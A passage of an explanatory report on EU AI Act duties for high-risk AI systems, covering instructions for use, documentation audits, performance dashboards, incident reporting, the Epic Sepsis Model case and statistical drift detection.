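Or it could write:

> The tool shortlists 90% of well-qualified applicants with single-column CVs, but only 70% of those with two-column CVs. Look for profiles in which most jobs have no dates. Read those CVs yourself before you reject anyone. If more than half of the profiles for a vacancy look like this, do not use the ranking, and contact us.

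In the same vacancy, 60 of the 400 applicants are well qualified. One hundred applicants sent two-column CVs, and 20 of those are well qualified. The tool can be expected to miss 6 of those 20 (30%) and 4 of the other 40 well-qualified applicants (10%). It shortlists 80 people and rejects 320, including 10 who deserved a place.

A recruiter who has read only the vague version expects 6 misses and doesn't know where to look for them. Reading all 320 rejected CVs would find everyone the tool missed but would defeat the purpose of the tool. Reading 86 of them at random would find two or three of the missed applicants on average. A recruiter who has read the usable version can instead read the 86 rejected two-column CVs and find all 6 people the tool missed in that group. This search would not find the other 4, because the provider knows of no pattern in those errors.

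The vague version also leaves the recruiter to guess how much variation is too much to keep relying on the ranking. From the second version, the recruiter would know to set the ranking aside if a design college's graduates all applied with two-column CVs.

Recruiters are unlikely to discover the problem from experience, because good applicants the company rejects go to work elsewhere, and nobody tells the recruiters that the tool was wrong.

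*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues, 2026) warns that the format, language and template of CVs may affect a tool's scores. The paper presents a compliance checklist developed with staff of the Italian bank Intesa Sanpaolo. One of its 488 guiding questions asks whether the instructions cover the characteristics and limitations of the input, validation and testing data.

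Even precise numbers are of limited use if the instructions leave out the sign to look for and the action to take. *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, which examines public summaries of AI medical devices in the United States, observes that a summary can report performance for subgroups without making clear who should deal with any resulting harm. If the provider of the ranking tool gave only the 70% figure, the recruiter might assume that the software corrected for it.

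### Informing an organisation and enabling a person

Article 13 requires the provider to give the instructions to the deployer, which is usually a company or public body, while Article 14(4)(a) concerns what individual overseers are able to do. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) divides both articles into separate requirements and classifies only 2 of the 16 in Article 13 as addressing risks specific to AI. The other 14 mainly specify what the instructions must contain. In Article 14, 8 of the 12 requirements address AI-specific risks, including the risk that overseers do not understand the system well enough.

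Complete instructions for use can therefore satisfy Article 13 while the system fails Article 14(4)(a). Suppose the provider includes the usable warning about two-column CVs, but the tool's screen shows only names and scores. The recruiter knows that missing dates are a sign of trouble but cannot see whether any are missing, so the provider has not supplied a system that the recruiter can properly monitor.

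*Regulating AI Agents* calls it naive to assume that designers can make a system's relevant behaviour understandable to overseers in real time. The criticism seems too strong for the ranking tool, since a column of dates beside the scores would solve much of this particular problem.

If the personnel director files the instructions and never passes them on, the fault lies mainly with the deployer, under Article 26.

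The harder case is a recruiter who has the instructions but cannot use them, for example because the warning is on page 96 of 140 and uses statistical terms. *Recital 72* supports the view that a provider should write for recruiters' level of knowledge, since it can foresee that they will oversee a recruitment tool. On that reading, the instructions themselves breach Article 13. This weakens the argument that it is enough for the company's data analyst to understand them because Article 13(2) requires the information to be comprehensible "to deployers". The gap between Articles 13 and 14 is therefore narrower than their wording suggests, but it remains because instructions cannot add a missing column to the overseer's screen.

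Some evidence suggests that people would struggle to find information in instructions that simply followed the Act's list. In *Transparency in healthcare AI*, Spagnolli, Tolomini and colleagues (2026) turned Article 13(3) into 12 section titles and surveyed 812 managers, health professionals, patients and IT workers. Each participant saw two of 24 questions that a user of a medical device might ask, and chose the section most likely to answer each one. For the question about whether a person oversees the device, 71% chose the same section. An overseer would need to know which patients the device does not suit, but only 44% chose the most popular section for that question.

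Buyers and users of a system may also want different information. The question about which types of patients were underrepresented in the tests ranked second of the 24 for relevance among health professionals and tenth among managers. The question about whether training was available ranked seventh and 21st. These rankings are rough, because only about ten health professionals rated each question. Participants also saw titles rather than a finished document, and Spagnolli and colleagues did not test whether anyone understood the contents. The results still give providers some reason to try out their instructions on the people who will oversee the system, and not only on the managers who sign the contract.

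### What providers document in practice

Article 13 does not apply yet, so nobody can audit compliance with it. The closest evidence comes from documents that developers publish voluntarily or under other laws.

Many developers publish a model card, a short document that accompanies a model and describes its uses, training, test results and limits. *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends model cards for recording much of what Article 13(3)(b) requires. Liang, Rajani and colleagues (2024), in *What's documented in AI?*, analysed 32,111 cards from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, as they stood in October 2022. Only 17.4% had a section on limitations and 15.4% had one on evaluation, while 74.3% described the training. Of the cards for the 100 most downloaded models, 39% had a limitations section. Developers who reported results tended to give one figure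 for a whole test set, which can hide poor performance on particular groups.

Only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed the limitations of the model itself, so about 5% of all the cards did. Among the top 100, 89.2% of the limitations sections included a disclaimer, such as a warning not to use the model in production, but such disclaimers protect the developer more than they help an overseer.

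*Model Hubs and Beyond* (Kadasi, Kondam and colleagues, 2025), a later audit of a narrower group, found even less. It examined the cards of 500 popular models that classify the sentiment of a text, for example as positive or negative. Four people checked each card against the 39 elements of Hugging Face's template. They found no information on bias, risks and limitations for 96% of the models. Kadasi and colleagues also report that about 88% of the models' authors overstated performance, so an overseer who relied on the figures would often have expected too much. The two audits covered different models and used different methods, so they do not show that documentation got worse.

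Hobbyists and researchers write many model cards for software they give away, and a company selling a high-risk system should do better. Medical AI is a fairer comparison. In *A trustworthy AI reality-check*, Fehr, Citro and colleagues (2024) scored the public documentation for 14 radiology products with the CE mark, which a product needs for sale in the EU. The median score across 55 questions was 29.1% of the maximum. The documentation gave at least partial information on performance across demographic groups for five products, on patient groups for which users should be cautious for four, and on potential harm for only one.

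Fehr and colleagues gathered their list of products in January 2023 and looked only at public information. A hospital that buys a product may receive much fuller instructions. *Commercial AI for CT lung cancer screening* reports that detailed information on what CE-marked AI products do is not public, so outsiders still have trouble checking.

Kikuchi, Walston and colleagues (2026), in *Scoping review of regulatory transparency in AI-based radiology software*, avoided this problem by studying package inserts, which are required by Japanese law and written for the clinicians who use the product. Of the documents examined in the audits, these inserts are the closest to the instructions that Article 13 requires. None of the 20 products had results broken down by patients' age, sex or ethnicity, but three had results broken down by scanner manufacturer. One of the three, which detects lung nodules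 on chest X-rays, had a sensitivity of 80.6% on images from one manufacturer's machines and 75.9% on images from another's. A radiologist could use that difference to decide which images to check again.

The Japanese result suggests that a legal duty to supply a document does not by itself produce group results. Article 13 names these results expressly, which should help, but the words "when appropriate" may let providers omit them. The work involved is a better excuse for missing tests than for missing text. As part of the same study, Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models, and each took about 40 minutes on average. Finding out how a tool performs on two-column CVs, or on applicants over 55, takes new data and far more time.

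### Trade secrets and unforeseeable uses

A provider may object that a detailed list of weaknesses would reveal trade secrets. Competitors could infer from it which data the provider lacked, and applicants who obtained it could tailor their CVs to the tool. AESIA advises providers to be careful not to reveal sensitive information in a system's output.

Article 13 contains no exception for trade secrets, but it rarely requires a provider to reveal any. Most of its list concerns how the system performs and how to use it. More revealing material, such as the system's architecture, general logic and test logs, belongs in the technical documentation for authorities. A competitor would learn very little from being told that the tool misreads two-column CVs, and could discover this by trying the tool. The trade-secret objection is stronger for details of the training data, though the "or" in point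 (b)(vi) already gives the provider some choice about what to disclose. It is also stronger when the provider lacks the information because the supplier of an underlying model keeps it secret. The instructions go to deployers and not to the public, so a contract can require the employer to keep them confidential if applicants might use them to game the tool.

Providers can also argue that they cannot foresee everything customers will do. The Act largely allows for this, because point (b)(iii) covers only "known or foreseeable" circumstances related to the intended purpose or reasonably foreseeable misuse. The provider of the ranking tool should probably have expected an employer to use it to choose staff for promotion, but probably not to choose tenants for company flats.

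The provider's marketing can weaken this defence. The Act defines a system's intended purpose to include uses specified in promotional and sales materials, according to the definitions that the Future of Life Institute reproduces beside its text of *Article 13*. A provider whose website recommends the tool for promotion decisions cannot call that use unforeseeable, even if the instructions mention only hiring.

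A provider also doesn't need foresight to describe what it has tested. If it states that it tested the tool only on applications for office jobs, with CVs in English or German, a recruiter can treat warehouse jobs and Polish CVs as untested without a specific warning. But this helps only when the recruiter can tell that a case falls outside the tests. A CV written with a chatbot may look ordinary to the recruiter but differ from every CV the provider used in testing.

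## How can a dashboard show that performance has slipped, and what must follow?

A performance dashboard is a screen or regular report that compares the accuracy declared in the instructions for use with the results the system achieves in practice. The Act does not mention dashboards, but it requires records that could be used to build one and specifies who must act when the results are bad.

### Who must tell whom

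Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. These logs must help deployers monitor the system, help providers monitor it after it is sold, and help identify situations in which it may present a risk. The Act lists minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification systems, so most providers decide for themselves what to record. The appliedAI Institute's *Record Keeping*, an engineering guide, recommends logging inputs, outputs, timestamps, expected outputs and any changes that users make.

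The expected outputs are hard to obtain. A log of the marks that scan-reading software put on each image does not show whether the patient had a tumour. To find out, the hospital has to match the log with biopsy results, which are usually in a different database.

Under Article 26(6), deployers must keep the logs they control for a period appropriate to the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A bank that deletes its logs after six months cannot match them with loan defaults that happen a year after the decision. Six months is therefore probably too short for a credit model, although data protection law may limit how long the bank can keep the data.

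Article 26(5) requires the deployer to monitor the system "on the basis of the instructions for use" and, where relevant, to inform the provider. Article 72 requires the provider to run a post-market monitoring system that "actively and systematically" collects and analyses performance data for as long as the AI system is in use. This data "may be provided by deployers", but Article 72 gives the provider no power to demand it. The Commission must publish guidance and a template for the provider's monitoring plan by 2 September 2027. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* describes the template as voluntary.

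The table combines the reporting duties in Article 26(5) with those in the European Commission's *Article 73*. A market surveillance authority is the national body that checks products on the market.

| Situation | Who must tell whom | How quickly | Must the deployer suspend use? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The deployer has relevant performance data | Deployer tells provider | No time limit | No |
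| The deployer has reason to consider that the system may present a risk even when used as instructed | Deployer tells provider or distributor, and the authority | Without undue delay | Yes |
| The deployer identifies a serious incident | Deployer tells provider first, then importer or distributor and the authorities | Immediately | Only if the condition in the row above is also met |
| The provider links a serious incident to the system, or finds a link reasonably likely | Provider tells the authority where the incident occurred | Immediately, and within 15 days of awareness at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | Article 73 does not say, but the provider must investigate and take corrective action |

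Providers whose systems the AI Office supervises report serious incidents to that office instead, under an amendment that the Future of Life Institute reproduces.

The condition for suspending use is easy to meet, because the deployer needs only "reason to consider" that the system "may" present a risk. The product safety law to which the Act refers defines a risk as potential harm beyond what is reasonable and acceptable for the product's intended purpose. The declared error rate is a natural starting point for deciding what is acceptable. A hospital that waits for statistical proof of a decline before suspending use may therefore already have broken Article 26(5). The article does not state what a deployer must establish before resuming use.

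A drop in performance is a serious incident only if it leads to one of the harms that the Act lists. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) counts it as a malfunction when a system fails to achieve the performance stated in its technical documentation, and gives "significant drops in accuracy" as an example. It does not define "significant". The link to the harm can be indirect, as when a doctor relies on a wrong image analysis and the patient is harmed. For breaches of fundamental rights obligations, the draft covers only significant interference on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender.

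The same draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours for deployers. If the provider does not answer within 24 hours, the deployer takes over the provider's reporting duties. A hospital therefore needs to know in advance who would write such a report.

Repairing the system too quickly can also cause trouble, because the provider must tell the authorities before carrying out any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The European Commission's draft lists software updates, modified log files and disabled monitoring tools among the changes to consider.

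Medical devices and banks have partly separate rules. For medical devices, Article 73 requires reports only of breaches of fundamental rights obligations, so the maker of scan-reading software would report a death from a missed tumour under medical device law. A bank that complies with financial rules on internal governance counts as fulfilling its monitoring duty under Article 26(5). That exception mentions only monitoring, so the bank apparently still has to suspend a dangerous model and report incidents.

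### Do Articles 72 and 73 apply yet?

Sources disagree about when these requirements start to apply. Digital Policy Alert's database entry *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* gives 2 August 2026 for AI in products under Section A of Annex I. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 73* gives the same date for incident reporting in general. But *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, ties incident reporting to the postponed dates for high-risk systems, December 2027 and August 2028.

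The wording supports the earlier date for Articles 72 and 73. The amended text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 113* sets 2 August 2026 as the general date of application and postpones only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III. Those sections include Articles 12 and 26, but Articles 72 and 73 are in Chapter IX.

In practice, the later dates probably apply. Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, has itself been postponed. The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market also covers the whole Regulation, not just Chapter III. It is therefore hard to identify a provider that Article 73 binds in December 2026. A cautious provider could still start building a monitoring system now, because the work takes time.

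The guidance on serious incidents is also late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025, but the Commission published only a draft that September. *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* invited comments until 7 November 2025, and a Latvijas Banka page written after the Omnibus still lists the document as a draft.

### How much can one month's results prove?

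Suppose the instructions for the scan-reading software declare a sensitivity of 90%. In one month the hospital has 50 patients with tumours, and the software detects the tumours in 42 of them. The dashboard shows a sensitivity of 84%, six percentage points below the declared figure.

The shortfall could easily be chance. At a true sensitivity of 90%, the software would miss five tumours in an average month, but it would miss eight or more in about one month in eight. A dashboard can show this uncertainty with a 95% Wilson interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value about 95% of the time. With *p* as the observed share, *n* as the number of cases and *z* = 1.96, the interval is:

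[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] ÷ (1 + *z*²/*n*)

For 42 out of 50, this gives a range of about 71.5% to 91.7%. The range includes both the declared sensitivity of 90% and a sensitivity of 75%, so the month's result neither proves nor rules out a drop.

The hospital can calculate how many cases it would need to detect a real fall from 90% to 84%. The usual formula, for a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, is:

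*n* = [1.96√(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84√(0.84 × 0.16)]² ÷ (0.90 − 0.84)² ≈ 223

That is roughly 225 patients with tumours, or four and a half months of results. By then the software would have missed about 13 more tumours than it would have at 90%. A larger fall can be detected much sooner. By the same formula, which is rough for small numbers, detecting a fall to 70% takes about 24 such patients, or two weeks of results.

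The provider can detect a fall in performance sooner by pooling results. Five hospitals with 50 cases each would together supply enough data in one month to detect a fall that affected all of them. Deployers therefore have a good reason to send the provider their results, even though Article 26(5) sets no reporting schedule. Pooling would help little if only one hospital had a problem, because a fall to 84% there would lower the combined figure only to 88.8%.

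### Control charts and thresholds

Factories have used control charts since the 1920s to distinguish ordinary variation from a change that needs attention. A control chart plots each month's result around the expected value, with limits that a stable process would rarely cross, traditionally set three standard deviations from the expected value. For 50 cases a month and an expected detection rate of 90%, one standard deviation is √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 50), or 4.2 percentage points, so the lower limit is about 77%. The result would fall below that limit only if the software missed at least 12 tumours in a month.

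That limit produces very few false alarms, but it also misses most moderate declines. The table compares it with two stricter limits.

| Misses out of 50 that trigger an alarm | Chance of an alarm if sensitivity is still 90% | Chance of an alarm if it has fallen to 84% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 or more | 12% | 56% |
| 10 or more | 2.5% | 27% |
| 12 or more | 0.3% | 9% |

With the traditional limit, the hospital would wait almost eleven months on average for its first alarm after a fall to 84%. If it acted on eight misses, it would usually notice the fall within two months, but it would also have one or two false alarms a year.

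The best limit depends on what happens when a result crosses it. After eight misses, a radiologist might re-examine those eight scans, which takes an afternoon. After twelve, the hospital might suspend the software and notify the provider and the authority. The provider can state these limits and actions in the instructions for use.

Re-examining the scans may also reveal more than the total does. Suppose a new scanner produced the images for ten of the 50 patients, and all eight misses were among those ten. If misses were equally likely on every scanner, the chance of this would be less than one in ten million. The hospital would have strong evidence of a fault after one month, even though the overall figure was inconclusive.

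A cumulative sum chart can reveal small, lasting declines sooner than a chart that judges each month separately. Each month, the hospital might subtract 6.5 from the number of misses and add the result to a running total, resetting the total to zero whenever it would become negative. The 6.5 lies between the five misses the hospital expects and the eight it fears. Four months with 8, 7, 9 and 8 misses would bring the total to 1.5, 2, 4.5 and then 6. The total rises every month, even though none of those months would cross the traditional limit. The hospital can choose the alarm level by simulating how often a system that has not declined would reach it.

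### Results for different groups

An overall figure can stay the same while the system gets worse for some people. Suppose a provider collects 500 tumour cases, 400 from one manufacturer's scanners and 100 from another's. The software initially catches 92% of the tumours in the first group and 82% in the second, or 450 of the 500 (90%). After an update, it catches 94% and 74%. The total is still 450, so a dashboard that plots only the overall rate would show no change.

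Breaking the results down into groups leaves fewer cases in each. If the software catches seven of ten tumours in patients with dense tissue, the 95% Wilson interval for its detection rate runs from about 40% to 89%, which is too wide to be much use. Checking many groups also produces more false alarms. With 20 independent groups and a 5% false alarm rate for each, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

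The provider and deployer should therefore choose a few groups in advance, starting with those for which the instructions report weaker results. For small groups, they can collect data for longer or pool it across sites. An alarm for one of many groups is a reason to look at the cases, and a second alarm for the same group in the next period is much stronger evidence that performance has slipped.

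### When the correct answer comes late or never

All these calculations require ground truth, and hospitals and banks often have to wait for it. If a bank measures defaults within a year of lending, its dashboard for December 2028 shows how well the model performed on loans made in December 2027. The bank could use missed payments in the first two months as an early substitute, provided it checks whether they still predict defaults.

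The hospital also cannot count tumours that nobody has found, because patients whom both the software and the radiologist cleared do not have biopsies. If five more patients that month had such tumours, the software caught 42 out of 55, or 76%, rather than 84%.

A second reading of random scans would find few of those tumours. If one scan in a hundred shows a tumour, a monthly reread of fifty scans will include one only about every second month, and the software will probably have caught it. Such a check could reveal blurred images or a broken scanner, but it would take decades to measure sensitivity. Rereading scans that the software scored just below its threshold would find more misses, but the hospital would have to allow for that selection when it calculates the miss rate.

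The bank never gets some of the correct answers, because it learns whether the people it lends to repay, but not whether the people it refuses would have repaid. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) examines this difficulty in settings such as bail, where a court can see whether defendants commit crimes or miss hearings only if a judge releases them.

Selective labels can make a failing model appear to improve. Suppose a bank's model starts refusing self-employed applicants, most of whom would have repaid. Because they get no loans, their repayments are missing from the data. If self-employed borrowers default slightly more often than others, the overseer sees the default rate on the dashboard fall.

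Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which takes advantage of some judges being more lenient than others:

1. Take the defendants whom the most lenient judge released, for whom the outcomes are known.
2. Rank them by the model's risk score, and remove the riskiest until the release rate matches that of a stricter judge.
3. Compare the failure rate among those who remain with the stricter judge's own failure rate.

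The comparison is fair only if the judges receive similar cases, as they do when a court assigns cases more or less at random. It also cannot test release rates higher than the most lenient judge's. A bank could try the method if its loan officers vary in strictness, but not if it applies one model with one cut-off to everybody, because it would have no outcomes from a more lenient decision-maker to compare.

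Such a bank could instead approve a small random sample of the applicants its model rejects. This would give it unbiased evidence, but some of the loans would go bad, which would hurt the borrowers as well as the bank. Randomly releasing defendants whom a court considers dangerous would be much harder to defend. Where experiments are unacceptable, the overseer can at least track each group's approval rate alongside the default rate, because a sudden fall in approvals among the self-employed, for example, can be seen without knowing whether the rejected applicants would have repaid.

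### Estimating accuracy without the answers

Some dashboards estimate accuracy before the correct answers arrive. One common method uses the model's own probabilities. Suppose the scan-reading software flags 60 scans and gives them an average 70% probability of showing a tumour, so about 42 should show one. The other 4,940 scans have an average probability of 0.16%, so they should contain about eight more tumours. The software has therefore flagged an estimated 42 of 50 tumours, a sensitivity of 84%. The hospital can calculate this on the same day.

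The estimate is reliable only if the probabilities are calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the scans given a 70% probability of a tumour do show one, and remain calibrated for the new patients. They may remain calibrated if the only change is that the hospital sees more elderly patients of a kind that the provider tested well. They will not if a new scanner makes tumours look like healthy tissue, because the software will assign low probabilities to scans that show tumours and the estimate will count those scans as healthy.

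In *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) use a different method. They set a confidence threshold on labelled data so that the share of cases above it equals the model's accuracy, then estimate accuracy on new data as the share of new cases above that threshold. In their tests, these estimates were more accurate than those of earlier methods, but they also showed that no method can work without assumptions about how the data have changed. A dashboard should therefore label such figures as estimates, and the hospital should compare them with real results as these come in. Alerts on changes in the input data can give an early warning, but such a change does not by itself show that performance has fallen.

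### The Epic Sepsis Model

The Epic Sepsis Model shows how far a system's performance in use can differ from its developer's figures. Epic Systems, an American company that sells electronic health record software, built the model to warn hospital staff that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of American hospitals used it.

Epic reported an area under the curve of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. This measure is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen patient with sepsis higher than a randomly chosen patient without it, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at Michigan Medicine from December 2018 to October 2019 and found an area under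 the curve of 0.63.

At an alert threshold within the range that Epic recommended, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 stays that involved sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also gave staff alerts to deal with in 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those stays involved sepsis.

Epic objected that the study did not reflect the tuning hospitals do before they use the model. Changing the alert threshold could have raised sensitivity, but only by producing even more alerts, and it would not have changed the area under the curve. Differences in how Epic and the researchers defined sepsis and its onset may explain part of the gap. If so, a hospital would have needed Epic's definition to check the advertised figure.

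Michigan had already switched the model off when the study came out. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) reports that the hospital deactivated it in April 2020 because the pandemic had changed its patients and the model was producing spurious alerts. Covid-19 causes fever and other signs that the model associated with sepsis.

The number of alerts was enough to reveal this problem. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, found that daily alerts rose by 43% around the arrival of the virus, while the number of patients fell by 35%. A chart of alerts per patient could have shown the change within weeks, without data on who had sepsis. An accuracy estimate based on the model's own scores could have been misleading, because it would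 have counted many feverish Covid-19 patients as correctly identified sepsis cases.

However, counting alerts would not have revealed the low sensitivity that Wong, Otles and colleagues found. The model was already missing two-thirds of cases before the pandemic, when the number of alerts looked normal. Only a comparison with patients' actual diagnoses could reveal the missed cases.

### How many deployers check?

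The best figures come from American hospitals, which had no duty like Article 26(5). *Current Use and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence and Predictive Models in US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 2,425 hospitals. About 65% used predictive models, and 79% of those had models from the company that supplied their health record software. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had used local data to evaluate accuracy and 44% had used it to check for bias.

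The US government's health technology office reported higher figures for the following year in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023–2024* (2025). About four in five hospitals that used predictive AI said they evaluated its accuracy, and a similar share said they evaluated or monitored it after introducing it. Both surveys relied on hospitals' own accounts of their practices. A hospital that tested one model on 50 patients could give the same answer as one that reviews every model monthly, so the figures probably overstate how many would notice a fall from 90% to 84%.

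Nong and colleagues also found that local evaluation was more common in hospitals that had developed their own models, had high operating margins or belonged to a larger health system. A small independent hospital that buys its software is less likely to have a data analyst and has fewer cases to learn from. Such hospitals depend most on the provider's monitoring under Article 72, which relies on hospitals sending in their results.

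## How do drift alerts work, and when do they mislead?

A drift alert warns that the data a system receives have changed since the provider trained or tested it. Most drift alerts need only the system's inputs or outputs, so they can arrive on the day of the change, whereas the correct answers needed for a dashboard may take months to arrive. But data change constantly, often without harm, and some harmful changes do not show up in the inputs.

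### Three kinds of drift

Statisticians write *x* for an input, such as a loan application, and *y* for the correct answer, such as whether the borrower defaults. P(*x*) describes how common each input is, P(*y*) how common each answer is, and P(*y* given *x*) how likely an answer is for a particular input. They are linked by:

P(*x*, *y*) = P(*x*) × P(*y* given *x*) = P(*y*) × P(*x* given *y*)

| Kind of drift | What changes | What stays the same | Example |
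| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Covariate shift | P(*x*) | P(*y* given *x*) | An advertisement brings a bank younger applicants, who repay as often as similar people always did |
| Label shift | P(*y*) | P(*x* given *y*) | A hospital starts taking referrals, and 3% of its scans show tumours instead of 1%, but the tumours look the same |
| Concept shift | P(*y* given *x*) | Possibly P(*x*) | A factory closes, and people who look the same on paper default more often |

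Drift can even make a system's positive results more likely to be correct. Suppose scan-reading software catches 90% of tumours and wrongly marks 5% of healthy scans. When 1% of scans show tumours, about 15% of the marked scans really have one. After the label shift in the table, 36% do, although any tumour probabilities the software displays would now be too low.

A monitor that receives only inputs cannot detect a concept shift that leaves P(*x*) unchanged. Suppose a bank gets 1,000 applications a month, 200 of them from self-employed people, and the default rate among the self-employed rises from 5% to 15%. The mix of applications hasn't changed, so any statistics the monitor calculates from them stay the same, apart from random variation, and so do the model's scores. The bank can detect the change only from missed repayments.

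Prinster, Han and colleagues (2025) simulated a similar case in *WATCH*. They compare it to a sepsis model that uses only a patient's age, when a new microbe makes children especially ill but the mix of patients' ages stays the same. In the simulation, a monitor that used only the inputs raised no alarm, while one that also used the correct answers did.

Real changes often combine several kinds of drift. Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, give the example of a disease that becomes more common in an epidemic while mutations alter its symptoms. They argue that an alarm should distinguish harmful changes from harmless ones, whatever the kind of drift.

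### Testing one feature at a time

The Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) test compares a single feature, such as age, in a reference sample and a new sample. For every age *z*, it takes the share of people aged *z* or younger in each sample. The result is the largest gap between the two shares:

*D* = max over *z* of |*F*(reference, *z*) − *F*(new, *z*)|

If 40% of a bank's past applicants were 35 or younger and 55% of this week's are, *D* is at least 0.15. With 10,000 past applicants and 200 new ones, a gap above about 0.12 is significant at the 1% level, so the bank gets an alarm. With 50 new applicants, the gap would have to exceed 0.23. With 100,000 people in each sample, a gap of 0.01 is enough, even though a change that small would rarely matter.

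The population stability index (PSI), which banks often use, divides a feature into bands and compares the share of cases in each:

PSI = sum over bands of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

With two age bands, split at 35, the bank's PSI is 0.15 × ln(0.55 ÷ 0.40) − 0.15 × ln(0.45 ÷ 0.60), or about 0.09. A common alarm threshold is 0.2, so the change that triggered the KS alarm would not trigger a PSI alarm.

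A fixed threshold does not account for sample size. With ten bands and a large reference sample, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 9 ÷ *m* for *m* new cases, which is 0.18 for a batch of 50. Singh (2026), in *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf*, drew a batch of cases each day for 30 days from an unchanging dataset with 14 features. PSI raised a false alarm on all 30 days with batches of 50, on an average of 12.2 days with batches of 150, and on 1.6 days with batches of 200. These figures fit the arithmetic well, but this is a small study of one dataset, and its figures for the KS test are hard to trust because they are identical with and without a correction for multiple tests.

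### Testing whole cases

Tests on single features miss changes in how features combine. If a bank's young applicants used to have low incomes and its older applicants high ones, and this pattern has since reversed, the overall spread of ages and of incomes may not have changed.

Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) compares whole cases. It uses a similarity score *k*, which is 1 for two identical cases and close to 0 for two very different ones:

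MMD² = average *k*(old, old) + average *k*(new, new) − 2 × average *k*(old, new)

If nothing has changed, old cases resemble new ones as much as they resemble each other, and the result is close to zero. To see how large a result chance alone could produce, the analyst mixes the two samples, splits them at random many times and recalculates the result each time. The test raises an alarm if very few random splits give a result as large as the original one.

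Another method is to train a classifier to tell old data from new. The analyst trains it on half of the cases and tests it on the rest. If it correctly labels 120 of 200 test cases, the data has probably changed, because guessing would do that well only about three times in a thousand. The classifier can also pick out the cases that look most typical of the new data, so that a person can examine those first.

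### Forty features, every day

Suppose a bank tests 40 independent features every working day, each at the 1% level. If nothing has changed, the chance of at least one alarm on a given day is:

1 − 0.99⁴⁰ ≈ 33%

That means false alarms on about 83 of 250 working days. Real features are usually correlated, so the false alarms tend to fall on fewer days, but the bank should still expect about 100 of them a year.

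The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of features. The bank then tests each feature at a threshold of 0.025% and gets a false alarm on only two or three days a year, but it misses more real drift. Suppose the bank receives 400 applications a day, and the share from self-employed people rises permanently from 20% to 24%. The table shows approximate results for a simple test of that share.

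| Schedule and level for each feature | Expected false alarms a year, counted in days or weeks | Chance that one test catches the rise | Average wait in working days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Daily, 1% | 83 | 30% | 3 |
| Daily, 0.025% | 2.5 | 6% | 17 |
| Weekly, 0.025% | 0.5 | 78% | 6 |

The uncorrected daily test is the quickest, but its alarms mean little because it raises one on a third of days even when nothing has changed. For a small, lasting change like this one, testing a whole week's applications together is much better than running the corrected test every day. A weekly test would be too slow for a sudden failure, such as a broken link to the bank's income records, so the bank could add a simple daily check, such as one that raises an alarm when more than 5% of incomes are missing.

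### Tests that limit false alarms for as long as they run

Even one feature will eventually produce a false alarm if the bank keeps testing it. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated repeating a statistical test with a 10% false alarm rate as new data arrived, and the chance of at least one false alarm soon rose above 10%. Dividing the 10% among all future tests keeps the overall chance within 10%, but makes real changes much harder to detect.

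Sequential tests avoid much of that loss. Prinster and colleagues explain the idea as a series of bets. A gambler starts with €1 and repeatedly bets that the data have changed, at odds that would be fair if they had not. As long as nothing has changed, the chance that the gambler's money ever reaches €100 is at most 1%. A monitor that raises an alarm when the money reaches €100 therefore has at most a 1% chance of raising a false alarm, however long it runs.

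A bank with 40 independent features could split the €1 equally among them and keep the same guarantee. If only one feature changed, its stake would have to grow 4,000-fold rather than 100-fold to trigger the alarm on its own, which takes about 1.8 times as long at a steady rate of growth.

Podkopaev and Ramdas apply sequential testing to the error rate itself, so that harmless drift does not cause an alarm:

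1. Measure the error rate on a reference sample and calculate an upper limit for the true rate.
2. Choose how large an increase to tolerate.
3. As correct answers arrive, keep updating a lower limit for the current error rate, using a formula that stays valid however often anyone checks it.
4. Raise an alarm when the lower limit exceeds the upper limit plus the tolerated increase.

Suppose the reference error rate is 10%, its upper limit is 12.5%, and the hospital tolerates an increase of five percentage points. The alarm goes off when the lower limit for the current rate rises above 17.5%.

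One experiment tested a handwritten-digit recognition model on images altered in several ways. Moving the digits within the image did the most damage, though it looked like the mildest change to a person. An overseer therefore cannot reliably judge how harmful a change will be from how the new data looks.

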